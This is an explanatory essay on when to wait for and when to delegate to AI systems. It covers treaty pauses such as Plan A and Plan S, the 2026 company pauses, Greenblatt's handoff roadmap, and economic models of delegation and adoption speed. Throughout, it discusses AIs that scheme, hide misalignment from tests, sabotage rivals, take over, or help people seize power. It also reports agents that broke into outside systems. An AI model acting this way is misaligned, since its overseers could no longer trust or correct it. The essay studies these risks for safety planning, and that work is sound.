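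The date is meant to change with circumstances. Kokotajlo says the best delay in the group's modelling was fairly close to ten years, but he would wait longer if alignment looked poor or society was in turmoil. He would wait less if several independent lines of evidence showed that the AIs were aligned and the next government seemed likely to abandon the agreement. This resembles the policy from Bostrom's model of repeated testing, where the launch date depends on the test results. But "very certain" has no number attached, so the two governments could easily disagree about whether they had reached it.

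Alignment may not be enough either. In a comment on *AI 2040 Plan A*, a co-author conceded that making AIs philosophically competent enough to take over such decisions may be very difficult, and wished the group had thought about this more carefully.

Kokotajlo wants the governments to extend the pause if nobody solves alignment, so that they keep the option to hand over to AI without being obliged to. "We're not forced to hand off to superintelligence," he said.

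That right could expire, however. Alexander points out that the START nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. An AI agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten years and a 21% chance of surviving thirty. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms keep improving, so a dangerous AI that needs a giant data centre today might eventually need only a university's computers, and inspectors could not find every set of computers that size. For these reasons Alexander thinks the agreement has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two, even though on paper it can run indefinitely.

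The group puts the chance of governments adopting something like the plan at between 5% and 20%, and doesn't claim that the plan would be safe. Even if governments did adopt it, Kokotajlo cites a chance of about 15% that it would end in total catastrophe. Overall, he expects that nobody will solve these problems in time. The case for waiting is that every other plan he knows of is worse.

### Stopping instead of slowing

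Some advocates would stop sooner. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a draft treaty, starts from the claim in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. It proposes that even if the chance were "only" 10%, governments should postpone superintelligence until people know how to make it safe, which could take decades.

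Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using the AI applications that are safe today. It would cap the number of calculations anyone may use to train a model, and inspectors would track chips and check what they are used for. It would also restrict dangerous research, so a company couldn't get around the cap by finding a more efficient method.

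The AI Futures Project calls a halt of this kind Plan S and treats it as a serious rival to its own proposal, Plan A. The group considers Plan S better if the agreement would be stable and if stronger AIs would either help little with safety research or add more risk than they removed. It considers Plan A better if the agreement is fragile and those AIs would be both useful and safe to work with. The group fears that even a well-run Plan S would plausibly collapse within about a decade, and that the race would then resume with little gained from the delay.

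The group has run about a hundred role-playing exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. In about ten of them, the United States and China had already agreed in principle to something like Plan A, and these went better on average. In roughly two that went badly, the players limited computing power without looking at what companies did with the rest. The limits were so tight that alignment research hardly advanced in several years. A new American administration then lifted them, and misaligned AIs took over. The exercises are weak evidence, since whoever plays the AIs decides whether they are aligned. But they do illustrate a point from option theory, that a delay is worth very little if it produces no new information.

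### Why a joint slowdown makes waiting cheaper

Both proposals assume that everyone who matters slows down together. According to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Plan A is attractive because it lets both countries take the time they need without worrying that the other is racing ahead. The agreement would also slow the growth of the rogue threat, so waiting to rely on AI defenders would do less harm.

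In the earlier example of the monthly rule for waiting, with a rogue risk of 0.5% a month, the best wait was seven months and the total risk was about 8.1%. If an agreement cut the rogue risk to 0.1% a month, the best wait would be 22 months and the total risk about 3.1%. A developer that waits alone doesn't get this reduction, and it may do better to delegate at once if its rivals race ahead. These numbers are illustrative, and they assume that the agreement doesn't slow the research that makes delegation safer.

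Kokotajlo thinks the contrast is less sharp for the country in the lead. Chinese companies take many of their ideas from American ones, by copying what is public, by training on the output of American models and, he assumes, by spying. He suggests requiring American companies to spend no more than 20% of their computing power on research and training, compared with perhaps half today. He guesses this would slow progress by 25% to 50% and slow China too, but says he hasn't worked the idea out in detail. If he is right, a leader that slows alone gets part of the benefit of a joint slowdown, while a follower gets almost none.

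In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a much shorter delay of a year or two. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (September 2026).

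Evaluators inside a company can report what it is doing, but they don't slow it down. The other two steps would, but they need rivals to cooperate. It is also unclear how much evidence about alignment researchers could gather in a year or two. Kokotajlo thinks solving the problem will probably take more than a year. A delay of a year or two could still be worthwhile if a much better alignment test were nearly ready, or if it gave governments time to negotiate a longer delay.

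### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with version 3.0. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change fits the argument that a developer that waits alone loses ground to its competitors. It also casts doubt on any plan that relies on developers committing in advance to conditions for waiting, because the company with the best-known commitment of this kind rewrote it as competition grew.

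Companies did pause later in the year, mostly after their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks in August. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations run with outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

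In late September OpenAI went further and paused other training of its most capable models, and any testing or use in which they operate tools. It said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026). Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of a newer model, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

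These episodes show that a leading company can stop valuable work at short notice without waiting for its rivals. But the pauses that had clearly ended by then had lasted only weeks, and the companies decided when to restart. OpenAI's condition for restarting concerned better safeguards for containing a model that misbehaves, and none of the companies committed to waiting until it could show that its models were aligned. Nobody has yet tried waiting as long as Plan A requires, and Anthropic's new policy suggests that a company would find it hard to do so alone.

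### The objection from politics

Plan A depends on governments making a long series of good decisions. Alexander admits that the scenario assumes America acts wisely, while its rivals behave as they naturally would. The AI companies would probably fight the deal because it would require them to publish their most valuable secrets.

Kokotajlo replies that what is politically possible can change very quickly. He points out that the Trump administration went from rejecting AI regulation to ordering a halt to deployment of one of Anthropic's Claude models, over fears that users could bypass its safeguards. The United States and the Soviet Union became allies almost overnight once Hitler had invaded the Soviet Union. In the group's exercises, Washington and Beijing quite often agree to shut down their data centres, but usually after an AI has gone rogue, when it is too late. This also supports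 the critics, because the shock that makes an agreement possible may be the disaster the agreement was meant to prevent.

Kokotajlo largely accepts a different criticism from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued that domestic concerns may shape each country's AI policy more than the race between them. Many Americans already want strict rules whatever China does. Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to follow. This approach could start sooner and wouldn't depend on a treaty, although it would slow AI development less at first.

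Plan A lets countries keep building data centres while it holds back better algorithms. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI progress could accelerate, worries that if the agreement broke down, companies could use years of accumulated chips to race to superintelligence far faster than if there had been no agreement. The threat to destroy the new data centres is supposed to prevent this. But a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would lose its own in return, so the rival might bet that it wouldn't carry out the threat.

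Davidson would rather halt data centre construction and let algorithms improve, since new data centres take time to build after a collapse. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative. He still prefers his own version because nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and because he thinks new designs are a bigger source of misalignment than more copies of familiar ones. Extra computing power would also let developers use safer but less efficient designs. He concedes that governments might back down from the threat of destruction if they thought the AIs were probably safe.

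### Hidden projects

If inspectors find 98.5% of the chips, a secret project could still run on the other 1.5%, but Alexander says the AI Futures Project calculated that it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo's argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. If someone could build superintelligence in two years with a tiny share of the world's chips, the big companies could build it in a few months with vastly more, so anyone who thinks secret projects are that dangerous should be even more alarmed by the open race. This shows that the open race is worse than the agreement, but not that people can safely wait under the agreement for as long as they like.

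A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that controlling chips is enough, because researchers might discover a method that needs only modest hardware, which they would then publish under Plan A. The commenter wanted strict limits on sharing AI research, like those on nuclear weapons work, with Chinese officials stationed in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another participant asked what would stop the two governments from secretly using such a method once both knew it. The commenter answered that the limits would mainly delay the discovery, and that if it came, the result would probably be fatal anyway.

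One of Plan A's authors was open to stricter limits if the political will existed, but objected that they would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and companies' safety claims. Publication helps both the people who check AI systems and anyone building one in secret, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. Kokotajlo accepts that a secret project would steal much of its progress from the open ones, so he wouldn't let the open ones advance too quickly.

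### When people explain the evidence away

Waiting for evidence helps only if the evidence changes what people do. The same commenter argued that most people who dismissed the danger twenty years ago did so because they doubted that AI would ever become this capable. AI has since become that capable, and many of them still dismiss the danger, so more published research may not persuade them either. Kokotajlo has a similar fear, and says the group's biggest concern is that regulators might approve a dangerous design because a company has made a persuasive case for it.

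Kokotajlo proposes giving regulators more time and information, and letting rival companies challenge each other's safety claims. This should work well against one company's false claim, but it would work less well if every company wanted the pause to end, since none would then gain by finding a flaw in another's claim.

Because a misaligned AI might hide its aims, advocates of waiting could mistakenly dismiss every good result as deception, and then the wait would never end. Kokotajlo avoids this in principle, since he says that several independent kinds of evidence pointing the same way would persuade him to move faster. He hasn't said which results, or how many, would be enough. For people who mainly fear that regulators will approve the wrong AI, he recommends Plan S, which bans building new AIs and so leaves regulators none to approve by mistake.

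## The case for relying on weaker AIs early

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, depends on rivals slowing down together. A company with a three-month lead over a less careful rival, and no prospect of a treaty, cannot spend ten years on alignment. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research considered this situation in February 2026. He thinks such a company should probably hand over fully to AIs, and choose ones only a little more capable than the job requires.

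In the handoff he describes, the AIs would do almost all the work of building their successors, choose the strategy, and deal with dangers from outside the company, such as a rival's misaligned AI or a hostile state. People would still settle long-term questions, such as how to govern the Earth, and the AIs would have to accept correction and shutdown. But if the AIs turned against the company, nobody could count on stopping them. In Kokotajlo's terms, the company would hand over trust and decisions together.

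### Why choose the weaker system

Greenblatt's main reason for relying on weaker AIs early is that he expects smarter AIs to be more likely to scheme and harder to align. People can also check a weaker AI's work more easily, so they can train it better even if it has no hidden aims. It would do less damage if someone stole it or an insider misused it. The company also has a better chance of containing it during training, when it might be temporarily misaligned.

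Greenblatt mostly dismisses the objection that a stronger AI would finish the job faster. AIs about as able as the best human experts might already run more than 30 times as fast as people. People need at least a few months before the handoff to work out how to make it safe, and a faster AI doesn't shorten that time much. Once in charge, the first AIs can decide whether to build a stronger one, and their speed lets them give the question far more thought than people could.

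In the power grid example, the government tested the same defender it could have switched on a period earlier, and the test cut the later risk from 10% to 5.6%. If the developer keeps upgrading the defender in the meantime, and this raises the chance of misalignment from 20% to 40%, the later risk with the same test is 9.7%, and waiting is worthwhile only if the window risk is below about 0.3%. If the stronger defender also hides its misalignment better, so that the test catches 60% of misaligned defenders instead of 80%, the later risk is 12.5%, and the government would have done better to delegate at the start.

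These numbers are illustrative, and the government could instead keep the old defender and apply the new test to it. That restores the original result as long as the old defender can still stop the rogue AIs of the day. So the harm here comes from the upgrades, not from the delay alone. Greenblatt likewise thinks slowing AI progress to prepare a better handoff would be great, but objects to building ever stronger AIs while putting off the question of how to hand over to them. He expects companies to drift into this because a handoff sounds scarier than training a more powerful model.

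### The least capability that will do

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen developed the idea in the alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040*. They define a minimum handoff capability as the lowest level of general ability at which AIs could take over from humans, if they were also trustworthy and had some extra training in their weak spots. Such AIs must at least be able to automate AI research and ongoing safety work. The definition covers only ability, so an AI can reach this level and still be misaligned.

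Nobody knows how capable that is. Larsen's 80% range is that AIs at the minimum would speed up AI research by between 5 and 100 times, and he says he is pretty uncertain even about that. The range is wide partly because AIs may lag at work that people cannot easily check, such as choosing a strategy or reasoning about a philosophical problem. Companies have stronger commercial reasons to improve AIs' programming, where tests quickly show whether the code works, than their judgement on questions where nobody can tell a good answer from a plausible one. If judgement lags far behind, the first AIs with enough of it may be dangerously capable at everything else.

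Greenblatt therefore wants developers to train the missing skills deliberately, for example with forecasting exercises that can be checked against what later happens. Developers could then stop at a lower level of general ability.

Greenblatt's proposal would face a serious problem if the job required learning as the best human experts do, mastering a new subject from very few examples. An AI with that skill could apply it to far more material than anyone reads in a lifetime, and might soon become superhuman. If it did, no weak AI could do the job. Greenblatt guesses that the job doesn't need this skill, because AIs can make up for slow learning with more data and speed. But he isn't confident, and says the possibility that it does makes a handoff look substantially less attractive than other options.

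### How to spend a short lead

The roadmap, written for a responsible company with a lead of at most a year, has four phases. The first has already begun and lasts until AIs triple the labour going into AI research. In the second, AIs are capable enough to speed up safety work and to cause serious trouble if they are scheming. The company keeps making them more capable, but under tight control. The roadmap's main concern is that a misaligned AI would use its research job to plant its own aims in the next model.

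The third phase is the pause, which starts at the minimum handoff capability, and the fourth starts with the handoff. The company must save some of its lead for the fourth phase, because the AIs need it to work safely.

The company pauses this late because stronger AIs get more safety research done in each month of the pause. Greenblatt expects the gain to be modest at first, with safety research going about 3 times as fast on average while AIs raise the labour behind AI research from 3 to 15 times its normal level. AIs speed up safety research less than other AI research because progress in safety is harder to check, which is worrying for a company that plans to make safety catch up.

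The authors allow that a company might stop before the minimum if it has a large lead or cannot control its AIs all the way there. Another might go past the minimum if it can still control smarter AIs and get more useful research out of them. The authors expect control to last a little beyond the minimum, but they aren't sure. If time is short, they would accept some risk of losing control while making AIs more capable, to have more time with the most capable ones.

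After the handoff, the AIs must keep everyone else from building a misaligned superintelligence. If they find a quick, inexpensive way to align AIs, they could give it to the company's rivals. If the method is slow or expensive, rivals in a hurry won't use it, and the AIs would have to stay ahead of those rivals, persuade governments to restrain them, or sabotage them. An AI defender allowed to sabotage other companies has far more dangerous powers than an agent that quarantines laptops, and its owners would find it much harder to tell whether it was using those powers for their benefit.

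### A start that is good enough

No company could make its first AIs perfectly aligned in a few months. Greenblatt hopes it won't need to, because if the first AIs are aligned, wise and competent enough, they will make their successors more so, and each generation will improve the next. He calls the range of starting points from which this happens the basin of good deference. If the first AIs start outside it, later generations would get worse instead.

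Suppose the first AIs are honest but too confident in their own research. They might notice the fault, tell people about it and train a more careful successor. AIs that only wanted their work to look good would have no reason to search for such faults, so each generation could be worse than the last. Schemers would not train more trustworthy successors either, since they would use the research to protect their own aims.

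Greenblatt suggests aiming for AIs that match the best human experts in safety research and judgement. Some critics object that these experts disagree deeply, so there is no sound judgement to copy. He replies that the judgement of any of several thoughtful people would probably do, including Kokotajlo and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, although they disagree a great deal. Poorer judgement within this range might make the work several times slower, but he doesn't think it would greatly raise the risk if the AIs had a moderate amount of time. Human researchers would have the same disagreements if they stayed in charge.

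Staying in the basin takes work that a careless rival can skip. If every hour spent making AIs more capable requires another half hour keeping them trustworthy, a company with a small lead can probably do that work and stay ahead. If it requires ten hours, a rival that spends none will soon overtake the company. Greenblatt thinks the figure could be close to zero or as high as ten hours, and would vary as AIs advance. The AIs could also gain time by negotiating with rivals or sharing safety methods.

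Greenblatt is pretty confident that something like the basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works or how hard it is to reach. Without such a basin, a company could still rely on AIs for other tasks, but couldn't put them in charge of their own improvement.

His most optimistic estimate is that AIs with a good start would have a more than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks, even with only about a month of lead, though he puts a question mark after the figure. This estimate leaves out the chance of getting a good start. If a rushed company had an even chance of one, and a bad start always ended badly, the overall chance of success would be about 45%.

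### Risk from inside and risk from outside

In a later model built to explain Greenblatt's argument, the company tries to keep the sum of two risks low. One is loss of control, in which the company's own AIs turn against it. The other is outside risk, in which the AIs are loyal but fail to deal with a rival or a rogue AI in time. These correspond roughly to the delegation risk and the rogue risk in the grid example.

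The company decides how much of its lead to spend training larger models, how to divide the rest between evaluating the AIs and letting them work, and how closely people oversee that work. Larger models are better at the job, but they are also better at scheming and probably more likely to do it, and training them leaves less time for everything else. Evaluation and further training make scheming less likely, but they don't make the AIs worse at it. Close oversight makes it harder for the AIs to defect, but it slows their work because they have to wait for people.

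The case for a full handoff rests on an estimate of how much work is needed. Suppose a rival is three months from building AI that can rapidly improve itself. Dealing with that safely might require breakthroughs that would take human researchers 25 to 125 years. To make them in three months, research would have to go 100 to 500 times as fast.

The model's author thinks AIs with human-level judgement could work fast enough. They might think 50 times as fast as people. Using 100,000 of them instead of 1,000 researchers might speed up the work by another factor of 10 to 20, since adding workers brings diminishing returns. Working around the clock adds a factor of three. These factors multiply to between 1,500 and 3,000, so the combined estimate could be three times too high and the AIs would still be fast enough.

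The AIs couldn't work that fast under close oversight, because people would have to read the research, learn the new techniques and develop a feel for them, which is roughly as hard as doing the work. The author guesses that better ways of checking might let overseen AIs work 10 times as fast as people, but not 100. At 10 times, three months would give two and a half years of progress, a tenth of the lowest estimate. The company therefore has to stop checking most of the work, and the handoff is safe only if the AIs aren't scheming. This is why the author recommends using the weakest AIs that can do the job.

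The case for a full handoff depends on the size of the workload. If the job needed only five years of research, AIs working 20 times as fast as people would finish it in three months, and better oversight might allow nearly that pace. The case would then be weak, and delegating in parts would look more sensible.

Delay can also create a need for stronger AIs, and training them causes more delay. Suppose a company has six months to do 50 years of research, and its AIs work 200 times as fast as people. The research would take three months, leaving three for evaluation. If the company spends four months on evaluation instead, it has two months left and needs AIs that work 300 times as fast as people. Training a stronger model takes a month, so it then needs AIs that are 600 times as fast. Another two weeks of training leave two weeks for the research, which requires AIs that are 1,200 times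 as fast. The company would then be handing the research over to AIs it had hardly tested, even though it spent four months testing the original ones.

A company could escape this spiral by refusing to train the stronger model and accepting that its AIs might finish only part of the work. The spiral also depends on a fixed deadline, but a rival's deadline can move.

### What its holders concede

Greenblatt says that handing over in a rush carries huge risks and that buying more time would be "highly preferable". He claims that a rushed company should hand over fully, but says he doesn't argue for this in the essay. The essay is mostly about how to make such a handoff go better, and for that purpose he assumes that someone else has dealt with scheming.

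This is a large assumption. He thinks most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months of lead comes from scheming, either by the AIs the developer hands over to or by earlier ones. So the essay sets aside most of the danger in the situation the roadmap plans for. It describes what a company should look for in AIs that aren't schemers, but not how to find out whether its AIs are schemers. His preference for weaker AIs addresses scheming only by making it less likely.

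Even if the AIs aren't scheming, he expects testing to be a mess if the company has to finish it in a few months, because it depends on human taste and labour that AIs cannot yet replace. He thinks it would be much easier if the company had a few years.

The roadmap, which describes itself as a very rough draft, is even more pessimistic. It calls misaligned AI takeover "arguably the most likely outcome" of the short-lead plan. It recommends the plan for a company with limited means, and predicts that real companies will do something much less reasonable.

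*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) compares five plans, ranging from Plan A, which needs the most cooperation, to Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Greenblatt's personal estimate of the risk of AI takeover is 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He still concludes that people should put most of their effort into Plan C, the short-lead plan, and Plan D, which leaves the work to a small team inside a company that mostly isn't interested. He wants people to prepare for a hurried handoff even though he thinks it is much more dangerous than a patient one.

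### Where the argument could fail

The explanatory model counts a handoff to schemers after one month as no worse than one after six. Its author admits that this is wrong, because in those five months the rival might stumble, governments might step in, or the companies might reach an agreement. If each month had a 5% chance of such an event, the chance over five months would be about 23%. An early takeover would eliminate that chance. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 are a small example of outside luck, since they gave any company racing against OpenAI some extra time.

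This is another form of the option value of waiting. It depends on the company surviving the wait, so a severe and growing outside threat weakens it. But a company has good reason to wait if it expects its AIs to be schemers and considers its rival's launch uncertain.

Another weakness of the roadmap is that it assumes a responsible leader, a company whose managers will slow down for several months to reduce the risk of takeover even though they lean towards pressing on. Greenblatt worries that managers might ignore their AIs' advice to slow down, or order them to go as fast as possible. A company might also avoid training AIs with good judgement if those AIs would tell staff that the company had been reckless. And AIs good enough at strategy to manage the transition could help an executive or a government seize power illegally. Human oversight wouldn't prevent this, because the people seizing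 power could switch it off.

Each leading company also has an interest in believing that the next company would be worse. Greenblatt and Larsen discuss an alternative in which the leader stops making its AIs stronger, lets rivals overtake it, and gives its safety methods to whoever eventually hands over to AIs. They think this might look like the obviously moral choice in hindsight. They warn that companies may be convinced by the usual objection, that rivals wouldn't use the methods properly, because it suits them. They also doubt that any chief executive would agree to be overtaken.

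It is also unproven that larger models scheme more. Many bad habits in AIs seem to come from training exercises that reward the wrong behaviour. A larger model might need fewer exercises, so people could take more care over each one, and it might turn out better aligned than a smaller model. If so, a company would have to choose between weak AIs that are easier to contain and strong ones that need less containment. Greenblatt accepts that such a trade-off could exist and says it would be hard to estimate.

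One reader of the model pointed out that an AI's aims might conflict with ours without the AI noticing, because it hasn't thought about them hard enough. Training it in philosophy and strategy, as Greenblatt wants, might make it notice. The model's author thinks this training would still help on balance, because the company could then rely on a smaller model that is worse at hiding its reasoning, but nobody has tested this.

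The remaining difficulty is that the 25 to 125 years, the factor of 50 for speed and the tenfold limit on overseen work are all guesses, and the case for a full handoff could disappear if one or two of them were wrong. The model comes with a warning that such a chain of assumptions is not a wise basis for deciding strategy. A company can still use the model to decide what to measure as its AIs improve, starting with how much faster they work when people check them closely.

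### What it shares with the case for waiting

Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040*, so he recommends both a ten-year delay and a rushed handoff, depending on the circumstances. Both plans have people keep AIs under control while the AIs help with safety research. Both would hold AIs near the level of the best human experts until people or trusted AIs know how to align much stronger ones. People would have years with such AIs before a handoff under Plan A, and months under the short-lead plan.

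The time available for delay also affects when to slow down. If a company can delay for only a few months, Greenblatt would save most of that time for the strongest AIs it can handle fairly safely. If the world could delay for decades, he might stop much earlier, perhaps at once, and work on safety in ways that don't depend on AI. With about ten years, he would slow down throughout, but save some time for the last step before the handoff and some for the AIs to use after it.

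The two plans differ on how much evidence is enough. Alexander wants to be "very certain" that the AIs are aligned. Greenblatt would hand over when his best guess is that doing so beats the alternatives, and he accepts that this could be extremely risky as time runs out. With little enough time, he thinks it could even make sense to hand over to AIs that are probably scheming, as a last resort. By the standard of the grid example, this is correct if having no defender is even more dangerous, but a mistaken estimate of that danger would then be fatal.

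Advocates of waiting may also need a plan like his. If the agreement behind Plan A collapsed after five years, each government would have a short lead or none, and its AIs would already be close to the minimum handoff capability. The government would know more about its AIs than a company racing today knows about its own, but it would still have to decide within months whether it knew enough to rely on them.

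## The case for delegating in parts and learning from use

Greenblatt's rushed company and the governments in Plan A both eventually hand most of the work to AIs. Advocates of partial delegation want people to start sooner, hand over much less at first, and use what they learn to decide what to hand over next.

In the power grid example, delegating at once carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, and waiting for the test was better if the window risk was below 4.7%. Suppose the government can also let the defender guard the most exposed parts of the grid while it waits, and that this stops half of the rogue attacks. If the defender is misaligned, its smaller powers give it a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 50%. With a 20% chance of misalignment, that adds a 1% risk. Limited delegation is then better than both plain waiting and full delegation if the window risk is between about 2%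 and 7.4%. These numbers are illustrative, but a government may choose badly if it considers only full delegation and plain waiting.

### Trusting an agent with one kind of decision

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when a person should let an agent decide for her. People already rely on agents whose aims differ from theirs. For example, a client may end up richer by hiring a financial adviser, even though the adviser charges fees she would rather not pay. How far an agent's aims can acceptably differ from a person's depends on how many kinds of decision the person hands over.

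Universal delegation means letting the agent make the choice, whatever the decision turns out to be. If the person delegating shares the agent's aims, she should do this only if she trusts its expectations completely, meaning that whenever she learns it expects something to be worth at least a certain amount, she comes to expect at least that amount herself. If their aims may differ, Herrmann and colleagues prove that universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment. The agent must share every preference between two actions that she would have after learning what it believes and wants. The theorem assumes that both of them maximise expected utility, that the agent knows its own beliefs and aims, and that the range of possible choices is rich. Real AI systems are less orderly than this, which probably makes universal delegation harder to justify.

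The requirement is weaker when the decisions are narrow. Suppose the only choice is whether to buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and the buyer thinks rain is as likely as not. An agent reports a 60% chance of rain before every wet day and 40% before every dry one. The agent is much too cautious. A buyer who knew this pattern and heard it report 60% would want a ticket at a price of 0.9, which the agent would refuse. But at any price, the agent's choices are at least as good as those she would make without it, so she should let it choose.

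Herrmann and colleagues compare an agent with its owner by how much each would lose through mistakes. A mistake is either accepting a gamble that loses or refusing one that would have won, and the loss is the amount lost or forgone. The owner should delegate if she would lose less on average through the agent's mistakes than through her own.

In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal chances. She expects to gain 2, so she always opens it, and her mistakes reduce her payoff by 1.67 on average. Bob can rule out one of the two values that aren't in the box. If he decided for her and shared her aims, his mistakes would reduce her payoff by only 1.33. But his own payoff is either 4 higher than hers or 3 lower, with equal chances, so he is sometimes too eager to open the box and sometimes too reluctant. His mistakes then reduce her payoff by 1.75. His misalignment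 slightly outweighs his extra information, so Alice should decide for herself.

In another example the box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars. Opening it loses $12.50 on average, so Alice leaves it shut. Bob can again rule out a value, but unlike Alice he feels gains and losses only in proportion to the square root of the amount. Even so, letting him decide earns her about $23 on average. Herrmann and colleagues then charge her a $50 fee and conclude that she should delegate anyway. However, their score for Bob leaves out the fee, and once it is included she loses about $27 on average. The example still shows that misalignment can be tolerable if the agent's help is worth more than it costs.

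An agent's reach is the range of choices open to it. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, but Alice can open only three boxes while Bob can open those three and two better ones. Alice earns 0.67 per box on average and Bob earns 1.9, so she should let him act for her. In an extreme case, she should delegate even to someone trying to hurt her, if his worst option is better for her than her own best one. Greater reach can also make outcomes much worse, because an agent may have terrible options that its owner never had.

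Owners can tolerate considerable doubt about a defender's aims if it can take only a few, fairly mild actions. But delegating in one context requires less alignment only if that context actually limits what the defender can do.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Partial delegation is also supposed to produce evidence. How fast people should hand over work depends on whether they can get that evidence by waiting or only by using the AI.

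Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that makes the economy grow faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some industries won't be able to give the technology up. People become more confident that it is safe as time passes without a disaster, and wider adoption doesn't speed up this learning. Under these assumptions, the best path starts slowly, with the industries where a disaster would do least damage, and speeds up once people are fairly sure the technology is safe.

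In their illustration, the new technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the industries using the technology couldn't go back to the old one. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows at 3.8%, it should take almost 60. A better technology should be rolled out more slowly here because its damage grows with its abilities, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits are far in the future.

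This result doesn't apply directly to AI defenders, because in the model a society that waits loses only some output and nobody attacks it. When AI progress also strengthens rogue systems, waiting does more harm as the technology improves. The advice to start where mistakes do the least damage still holds despite this difference.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the opposite assumption, that people learn only by using the technology. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of its possible uses that people have adopted. Adopting half of them reveals the harm half the time, and adopting all of them shows for certain whether the technology is harmful.

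Suppose a defender brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, does damage of 4 in each. If people could learn nothing from using it, they should use it only if the chance of harm is below 25%. At 35%, using it fully for one period loses 0.4 on average. But there is a 65% chance that it proves safe and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period, which adds 0.65 on average. The trial is therefore worth 0.25, provided people can stop if it goes badly. The table shows how much they should use the defender in the first period.

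| Chance of harm | Nothing to learn | Learning from use, can stop | Learning from use, can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full | Full | Two thirds |
| 27% | None | Full | 45% |
| 35% | None | Full | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

These figures follow from Gans's equations, although some of the formulas printed in the draft contain errors and would give different figures. Learning from use is a reason to delegate faster when people can stop, but when they can't, it makes optimists more cautious and leads mild pessimists to delegate a little.

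People can learn about AI defenders from laboratory tests and from real use. Gans thinks laboratory results carry over well when conditions outside stay the same, as they roughly do for drugs, and badly when people change their behaviour in response. Attackers do change their behaviour, which is a point in favour of learning from real use.

### A limit that rises with evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo combine both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society, and it cannot scale back down. The firm may know more than the regulator. It also gains more than the public if the technology is good, or suffers less if it is bad, so it tends to scale up too fast.

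Their remedy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may go by each date. The regulator sets the cap by working out what it would do if it ran the technology itself, using only its own evidence, and updates the cap as more evidence arrives. The firm can go more slowly than the cap allows without penalty.

Their first theorem is that this policy gives the public the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm might learn and however much its interests differ from the public's within those assumptions. If the firm goes slower than the cap, it does so because caution benefits even a firm that leans towards speed, so the public benefits too. Their second theorem is that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would still want to keep at every later stage. This matters for AI defenders because officials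 may abandon a plan that no longer suits them.

For a hospital network, the cap might let an agent quarantine ten machines an hour at first, then a hundred after some months of good evidence, and require a person's approval for anything beyond the cap. A vendor that distrusted its own agent could keep the cap at ten.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, explain why the cap has to be strict. When a technology's harms are rare and enormous, a company that sees no disaster grows steadily more confident. At any point it may be just confident enough to continue when the public, with the same information, would stop. A tax on further development can then fail badly, but a strict quota holds however optimistic the company becomes. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that a regulator should change the quota only when its own beliefs change. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions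 had set up sandboxes, where financial technology can be tried under limits. The European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI.

The theorems' guarantee that the public is protected from a firm's misjudgement assumes that the regulator interprets its own evidence correctly. The theorems also leave out attackers, so if rogue AI is growing stronger, the regulator has to account for the danger of going slowly when it sets the cap.

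### What a pilot has to teach

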